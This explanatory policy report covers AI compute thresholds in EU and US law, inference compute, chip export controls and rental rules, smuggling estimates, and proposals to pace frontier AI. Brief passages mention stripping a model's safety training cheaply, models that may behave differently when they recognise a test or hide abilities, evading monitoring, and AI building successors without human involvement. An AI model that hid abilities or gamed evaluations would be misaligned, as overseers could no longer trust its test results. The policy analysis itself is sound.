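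The one-third rule assumes that a modification needs a lot of compute to change a model's risks substantially. This is not always true, since researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200. The original provider is supposed to plan for such cheap changes in its risk assessment, although it can do little about them once it has published the weights.

### The American laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American rule to set a training compute threshold for AI models. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. Executive orders are easy to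 undo, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day in office in January 2025.

California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and also set up the planning for CalCompute. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and limits. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

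New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's version, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Company size | No minimum | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million |
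| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws mostly require companies to publish what they do about risk, while the EU also requires them to reduce it. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion.

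The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and called for a draft federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation and opposed broad federal preemption, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

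### How many models will cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

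| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows faster each year because of how developers divide their compute. They have used roughly ten times as much compute in total on models ten times larger, so each tenfold range of model sizes contains about the same number of models. Each time the largest run grows tenfold, another full range moves above the threshold. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the largest runs, this happens about every 17 months.

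The number of models in the forecast will differ from the number with legal duties, because some models are never offered in Europe or the United States and some large modifications will add new providers. The underlying database also omits many less prominent models, so the forecast is too low, especially for the EU threshold.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models now looks high. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and most of the rest went to experiments. If that is typical, fewer models will cross either threshold than Kumar and Manning expected. They also assumed that the best models would keep needing more compute, which Anthropic's recent disclosure makes less certain.

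### Strong models below the line

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Many used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion that cites Sam McCandlish. The disclosure matters more for the law than for estimates of progress. These models fall below the threshold in SB 53, so the duty to publish a report before release does not cover them. Many probably still exceed the EU threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports voluntarily, but a competitor with equally efficient methods might not.

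Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, warned that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he thinks the recent Opus 5.5 probably did too. By his rough calculation, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the best new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it today. Nesov's figures are guesses from prices and published training curves, and he has just had to lower his earlier guesses. But his point about the wording is sound, because the disclosure shows only that a model below the line can be among the best of its year, not that the very best models are below it.

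OpenAI's models give an earlier example. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the largest model the company had made. GPT-5, released six months later, was clearly better, but Epoch AI later estimated that it took less compute to train because OpenAI had shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. IT之家 reported that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the benchmark index Kaplan used to criticise a shared limit on pretraining loss, below o3's 149, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. A limit on compute has the same weakness as a limit on pretraining loss when a developer can improve a model by training it differently instead of training a bigger one.

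*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws around the world rest largely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models. The EU and California partly address this by also counting compute used after pretraining. But their counting rules can't correct for reinforcement learning that adds more capability per operation than pretraining does.

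### Compute spent at the time of use

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute people use to run it, and no threshold counts that compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* by repeatedly raising the limit on how many tokens AI agents could process and recording how many tasks they solved.

About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks needed a limit of at least 10 million tokens before agents could solve them, and some took 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. Extra compute helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within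 its usual limit.

AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The compute involved is tiny compared with training. The 400-billion-weight model from the worked estimate would need about 4 × 10^19 operations to process 50 million tokens, roughly a millionth of its pretraining total. Counting use as well as training toward a threshold would therefore hardly change a model's total, unless the count included all customers' use, which would measure the model's popularity more than its danger.

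The results pose a bigger problem for the duties that apply after a model crosses the threshold. A regulator that tests a model with a small token limit can badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. As token prices fall, abilities that were too expensive for most people at release become affordable without any change to the model. AISI recommends reporting a curve of results at different token limits instead of one score. It also found that newer models gained more from extra inference compute than older ones, so training still matters a great deal.

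### Raising the number, testing ability or regulating the company

The Commission can raise the EU threshold without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to raise it, but that the Commission had made no commitment. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

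Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to keep the number of regulated models steady has to rise about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. One meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve, by a factor of about six a year according to an estimate by Ho and colleagues. A regulator worried about pathogen design therefore has reason to lower the threshold, even as companies complain that it is already too low.

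Kumar and Manning also studied a threshold that moves with the field, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model in the worked estimate would exceed it only because of the compute used for reinforcement learning. The drawbacks are that companies often keep the size of their largest runs secret, and that a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

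Other critics want to rely less on compute. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, recommend that the EU reconsider thresholds because distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models weaken the link between compute and risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the authors are responsible for its conclusions. Kaplan prefers testing the finished model's abilities, including its ability to evade monitoring, and placing outside auditors inside the companies.

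Capability tests measure something closer to the danger than training compute does, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. However, the tests come late, and someone still has to decide which models are worth testing thoroughly. Their results also depend on the token limit, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

The third approach is to regulate companies by size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed triggers such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. This would cover all of a large developer's models, including efficient ones and those it uses only internally, and would fit the evidence that a company's total compute is a better indicator of its capabilities than any single run. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.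 SB 53 uses both compute and revenue tests, but the revenue test only adds duties for developers that have already crossed the compute line, so a rich company that kept every run below 10^26 would avoid them.

It would be better to apply the company-wide duties to any developer above either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, and to use capability tests to decide how strict each model's safeguards should be. Compute would then be a reason to look more closely, as Heim and Koessler intended, and an error in the compute figure would do less harm. Regulators would still struggle to notice a small developer that distils a dangerous model from a larger one, because neither its budget nor its training compute would stand out.

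## Restrictions on selling and renting AI chips

Compute thresholds impose duties on companies that train large models. Export controls apply earlier, by keeping some buyers from getting the hardware. The United States applied them to computers long before large language models existed.

### The limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers faster than a set limit to certain countries. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This was a peak speed, like the FLOP/s figures that chip makers advertise.

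In January 1996 the US government raised its export limits for high-performance computers and sorted all countries into four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The decision relied on a Stanford University study that concluded nobody could control the spread of such computers. GAO found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed how other countries could use the computers militarily. After the change, the number of export licences fell from 395 a year.

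The export limit on computer performance kept rising because ordinary computers kept getting faster. For countries of concern, it was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in December 2000, and in January 2002 the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000. A single H100 chip can do hundreds of times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed.

Clustering was a more basic problem. GAO told Congress in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was "ineffective" because a buyer could link many slower computers, each below the limit, into a system faster than the rules allowed. IT World Canada reported in 2002 that the Bush administration cited clustering as a reason to raise the limit and predicted that machines with 32 of Intel's new processors would soon be widely available. GAO replied that the administration had not justified the increase.

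### From computers to chips

Modern controls apply to the chip, which avoids part of the clustering problem. In 2000 anyone could build a cluster from office computers, but a frontier AI cluster needs accelerators that only a few companies can make.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, began these controls in October 2022 with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for sale to China if it exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

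BIS rewrote the tests a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new version dropped the link test and used two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = peak speed in teraflop/s × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres.

An H100 runs at about 990 teraflop/s at 16 bits or 1,979 at 8 bits, but its TPP is about 15,800 at both precisions. TPP therefore avoids the confusion over precision that affects plain speeds. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

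The density threshold makes it harder to evade the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones that buyers link together. If NVIDIA split the H100's design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the limit. But their density would still be about 19, and the rule also restricts any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600. NVIDIA would have to split the design into ten chips to avoid the restriction, and buyers would then have to link ten chips to replace each H100.

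NVIDIA designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a lower limit of 2,400, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at inference. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence too, though it relaxed this within months. Later rules also take memory speed into account.

| Start | What the rule restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
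|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with fast arithmetic and fast links | Amended in 2023 |
| November 2023 | Chips above limits on TPP and density, including sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad | In force |
| January 2025 | Sales of advanced chips worldwide, and the weights of some models | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for H200-class chips to China | In force, but NVIDIA says it has stopped shipping H200s there |
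| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force, with a grace period for existing providers |

### Worldwide allocation and sales to China

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where AI computing power went worldwide. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* summarises the rule, which required licences for advanced chips everywhere and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies in 18 close partner countries could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries were each allocated 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved companies could exceed this limit.

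Industry and allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. It did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes how, in the resulting gap, data centres spread through countries such as Singapore and rented computing power to Chinese companies.

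Meanwhile, the administration relaxed restrictions on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but from January it considered them case by case if their TPP was under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900, just under the limit, while NVIDIA's GB300 has about 40,000. The rule also limits sales of each product to China to half the volume sold in the United States, and the government takes a 25% fee.

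The House Foreign Affairs Committee released official licence figures on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's military.

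The administration approved sales that would have added at least 879,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock, but few of the chips seem to have arrived. No buyer had received any by May, and in July a Commerce official said very few had shipped.

### Why renting escaped the rules

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 H100s, installs them near Johor Bahru and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips never enter China, but the developer sends programs and data over the internet and gets back a trained model. Export law covers goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that a company selling computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

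The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not specify whether the ban covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

The rule of November 2026 still regulates the chips, but according to how people use them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in other countries. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a parent in China or another country under an American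 arms embargo. An owner who later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company also needs a licence, even if the chips arrived legally years ago.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, they perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly the pretraining total of DeepSeek V3, in about 64 days. The limit would not have prevented V3's training, but it rules out the much larger runs behind today's best models.

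Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, are exempt because Chinese internet companies use many chips for them.

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all of this. The Remote Access Security Act would clearly allow it to control rented computing power, but only the House has passed that bill. BIS had called for this change in the law before acting without it. National Law Review also objects to the claim that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which few companies in the region understood at the time.

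### Checking customers and locating chips

Since BIS regulates the user as well as the buyer, suppliers have to find out who the users are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter needs records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including checks for indirect ownership by Chinese companies. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. These checks are already law. A separate proposal from January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalising it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there.

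Customer checks do not show whether a chip has moved. One way to find out is to send it a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal from Singapore to a chip supposedly in nearby Johor makes the round trip within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km of Singapore and so cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can cause one.

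NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that can check a chip's location, but it has opposed making such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, called a location-check requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says NVIDIA's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

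A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could use signals, but the department could choose on-site audits instead. Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text asks for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

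On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that two other bills would also be attached. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China and, as introduced in the House, give Congress 30 days to block a licence. The Match Act would restrict equipment for making chips. None of the three bills was law in early December.

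### How many chips get through

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The charges have yet to be proved. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a large NVIDIA customer, after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted chips. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. He told senators on 3 December that he now believes it happens, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

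Trade statistics give an independent clue to chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is not proof of smuggling, because countries often record trade differently. That sum would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the $32,000 each that Colossus 2 cost.

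SemiAnalysis puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip. The larger figure may be right, since court cases and trade records would miss a lot of smuggling, but there is less public evidence for it. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

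ChinaTalk attributes about a fifth of China's compute to renting alone, or a third if one counts only clusters large enough for frontier training. In its model, the rented chips amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about six million. That is more than twice the 2.5 to 2.8 million in the ChinaTalk article on Huang's claims. ChinaTalk calls the new numbers illustrative, and the mismatch is a good reason to treat them that way.

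### What the controls have achieved

The strongest evidence that the controls matter is how hard Chinese companies try to get around them. They rent large numbers of chips in Johor, and their suppliers sought licences for 3.4 million chips, which would make little sense if domestic chips were good and plentiful. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs in six leading Chinese models that their developers had used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

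Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports estimates from IFP and Epoch AI that Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA. The Horinger data centre, which Huawei built with its own chips, is one example of this shortage.

The controls have done little to keep China from building large supercomputers for simulation, which was one of their original aims. The United States put a Shenzhen supercomputing centre on a trade blacklist in 2021, and five years later the centre's LineShine, which uses Chinese processors, was the world's fastest listed supercomputer. In 2015, Washington blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. A machine with Chinese processors topped the TOP500 the following year, though its designers had begun work before the ban. The controls have been more effective at limiting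 China's development of AI, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

The November rule is too new to judge by results. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Before then, Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. ChinaTalk estimates how long the rule will delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. In its model, each additional tenth of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the six-month delay in the title of ChinaTalk's article would require the rule to stop a little over half.

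Enforcement is the main uncertainty. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts that such a customer uses its chips to recommend videos, much of the compute rental could continue without a licence.

### Distillation and the capability gap

Chinese models perform much closer to American ones than one would expect from the difference in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power.

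If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with a sixteenth of a rival's compute is log 16 ÷ log g years behind. The gap is 21 months at fivefold growth, the rate for the largest training runs, and about 10 months at 30-fold growth, which includes better algorithms. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP estimate of 13 months, about half of which is recovered through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs.

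Distillation breaks the link between a developer's chips and its model's abilities because the student model benefits from compute that someone else used to train the teacher. If a Chinese developer distils an American model, the student's test scores partly reflect American chips that no export licence covered.

A strong Chinese model therefore does not show that China has enough chips or that the controls are pointless, because developers may also gain capability by copying. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. IFP's figure of a half is also less certain than it looks, since published research, good engineering or stolen weights could equally account for whatever the compute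 gap does not predict. Using the 10-month estimate would leave only three and a half months to explain.

Distillation also has limits. A student model tends to match its teacher on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, but may lag on others. American and British testers found that Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, was well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Chinese companies would still need chips to run a distilled model for millions of customers or thousands of AI agents, and a shortage may hurt them more in running models at that scale than on benchmarks.

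### Slowing China or speeding its chip industry

Advocates of tight controls, including Anthropic, argue that the US lead in compute matters most for a limited period, because AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. Some add that American companies can only slow down for safety if China does too. Huang and others reply that controls push China to build its own chips sooner, and that China would be easier to influence if it depended on American hardware.

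Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimated the outcomes of both policies. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under each, including the compute those firms rent abroad.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
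| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given level of Chinese chip output, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead. But Huang argues that strict controls would raise that output. If they turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have gained only a few years of greater advantage. Those years would matter a lot if AI is about to speed up its own development and much less if it is not. Controls probably affect Chinese output less than Huang suggests, because Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022 and has discouraged companies from relying on American ones. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

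The cost in lost sales is easier to see. NVIDIA tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Match Act would put some of that at risk. Companies use such revenue to pay for research, but for now NVIDIA can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers.

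The restrictions also burden other countries, which have little say in them. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers these countries likely routes to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales monthly, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, and warns that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption because they cannot qualify as "authorized" under another part of the rule.

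Scientists in these countries buy the same chips. A Brazilian university that wants one server of H100s for climate modelling now needs its supplier to get a licence, however small the order. TPP doesn't depend on what a chip is used for. A chip that did only the 64-bit arithmetic used in simulations would reach the 4,800 limit at 75 teraflop/s, not far above the H100's 64-bit speed of 67 teraflop/s. There is little hard evidence of how much research the controls have delayed. ChinaTalk describes BIS as remarkably slow to process licences, and a university has fewer staff to deal with that than a cloud company does.

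## Proposals to limit computing power by agreement

Export controls let one country restrict what others can buy, while newer proposals would have AI companies, or the countries where they work, accept limits on their own computing power. The main worry behind these proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human involvement. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a statement about it. They wanted governments to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" in case it was needed later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

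### Four things an agreement could limit

| Limit on | Example | Would cover | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | No run above 10^26 FLOP | Very large runs, which companies plan months ahead | Efficient models, distilled models, many runs just below the line |
| One cluster | No more than 10,000 linked H100s | Hardware capable of a forbidden run, before anyone starts one | Long runs on smaller clusters, experiments spread over many sites |
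| A company's research compute | A yearly cap on chip-hours for experiments | The search for better algorithms | Gains from better researchers, work relabelled as something else |
| Capability | No model above a set test score until safeguards exist | Strong models, however a company trained them | Abilities that nobody tests for, or that a model hides |

A limit on cluster size mostly sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 4,000 need a year. To prevent such a run, an agreement would have to limit both the size of the cluster and how long its owner may train one model. Even then, the owner could train the model further after releasing it, so inspectors would need to add up the operations across versions, as the European Commission already asks companies to do.

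As with legal thresholds, limits on operations or hardware apply before a model exists, while capability limits apply later but measure something closer to the danger.

### From voluntary delays to a treaty

The strictest detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement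 harder to verify, but people could keep using today's models.

Sixteen H100s, at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, would take two and a half years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, so hardly anyone could reach it using undeclared chips. The cap is far below current practice. DeepSeek V3's pretraining used more than three times as many operations, and Grok 4's training used 500 times as many.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, asked for much less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists its three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to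 be much harder. The essay does not call for a halt. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also endorsed it but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

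A second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

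A wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for capabilities research would matter because companies now finish new internal models so quickly. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. With a 90-day wait, each would have become available for capabilities research at about the time its successor finished training. AI would still speed up research, but always with a model one generation old.

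The Institute for Progress is more hesitant about pacing AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its costs, so most of their recommendations are preparations that would be useful either way. They propose that governments define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

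### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies instead agree on a pretraining loss that none would go below until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

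Pachocki's OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on a test set drawn from the company's own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are equivalent to choosing the next token from 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely options. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 2.0 options, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is his main argument for using loss as the measure, because loss tracks the process that produces unexpected abilities, while benchmarks test for abilities that people have already thought of.

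Loss also has an advantage over FLOP count because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency, which can give a company a better model from the same compute.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different test data, that loss does not correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The first problem is partly solvable. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set and got a loss of 0.819, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, and the result is comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Other developers divide text differently, so they would have to report loss per byte on a shared test set and keep that set out of their training data.

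The other weakness he lists, that loss ignores everything after pretraining, is the basis of Kaplan's reply on 4 December. IT之家 reports his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
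| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

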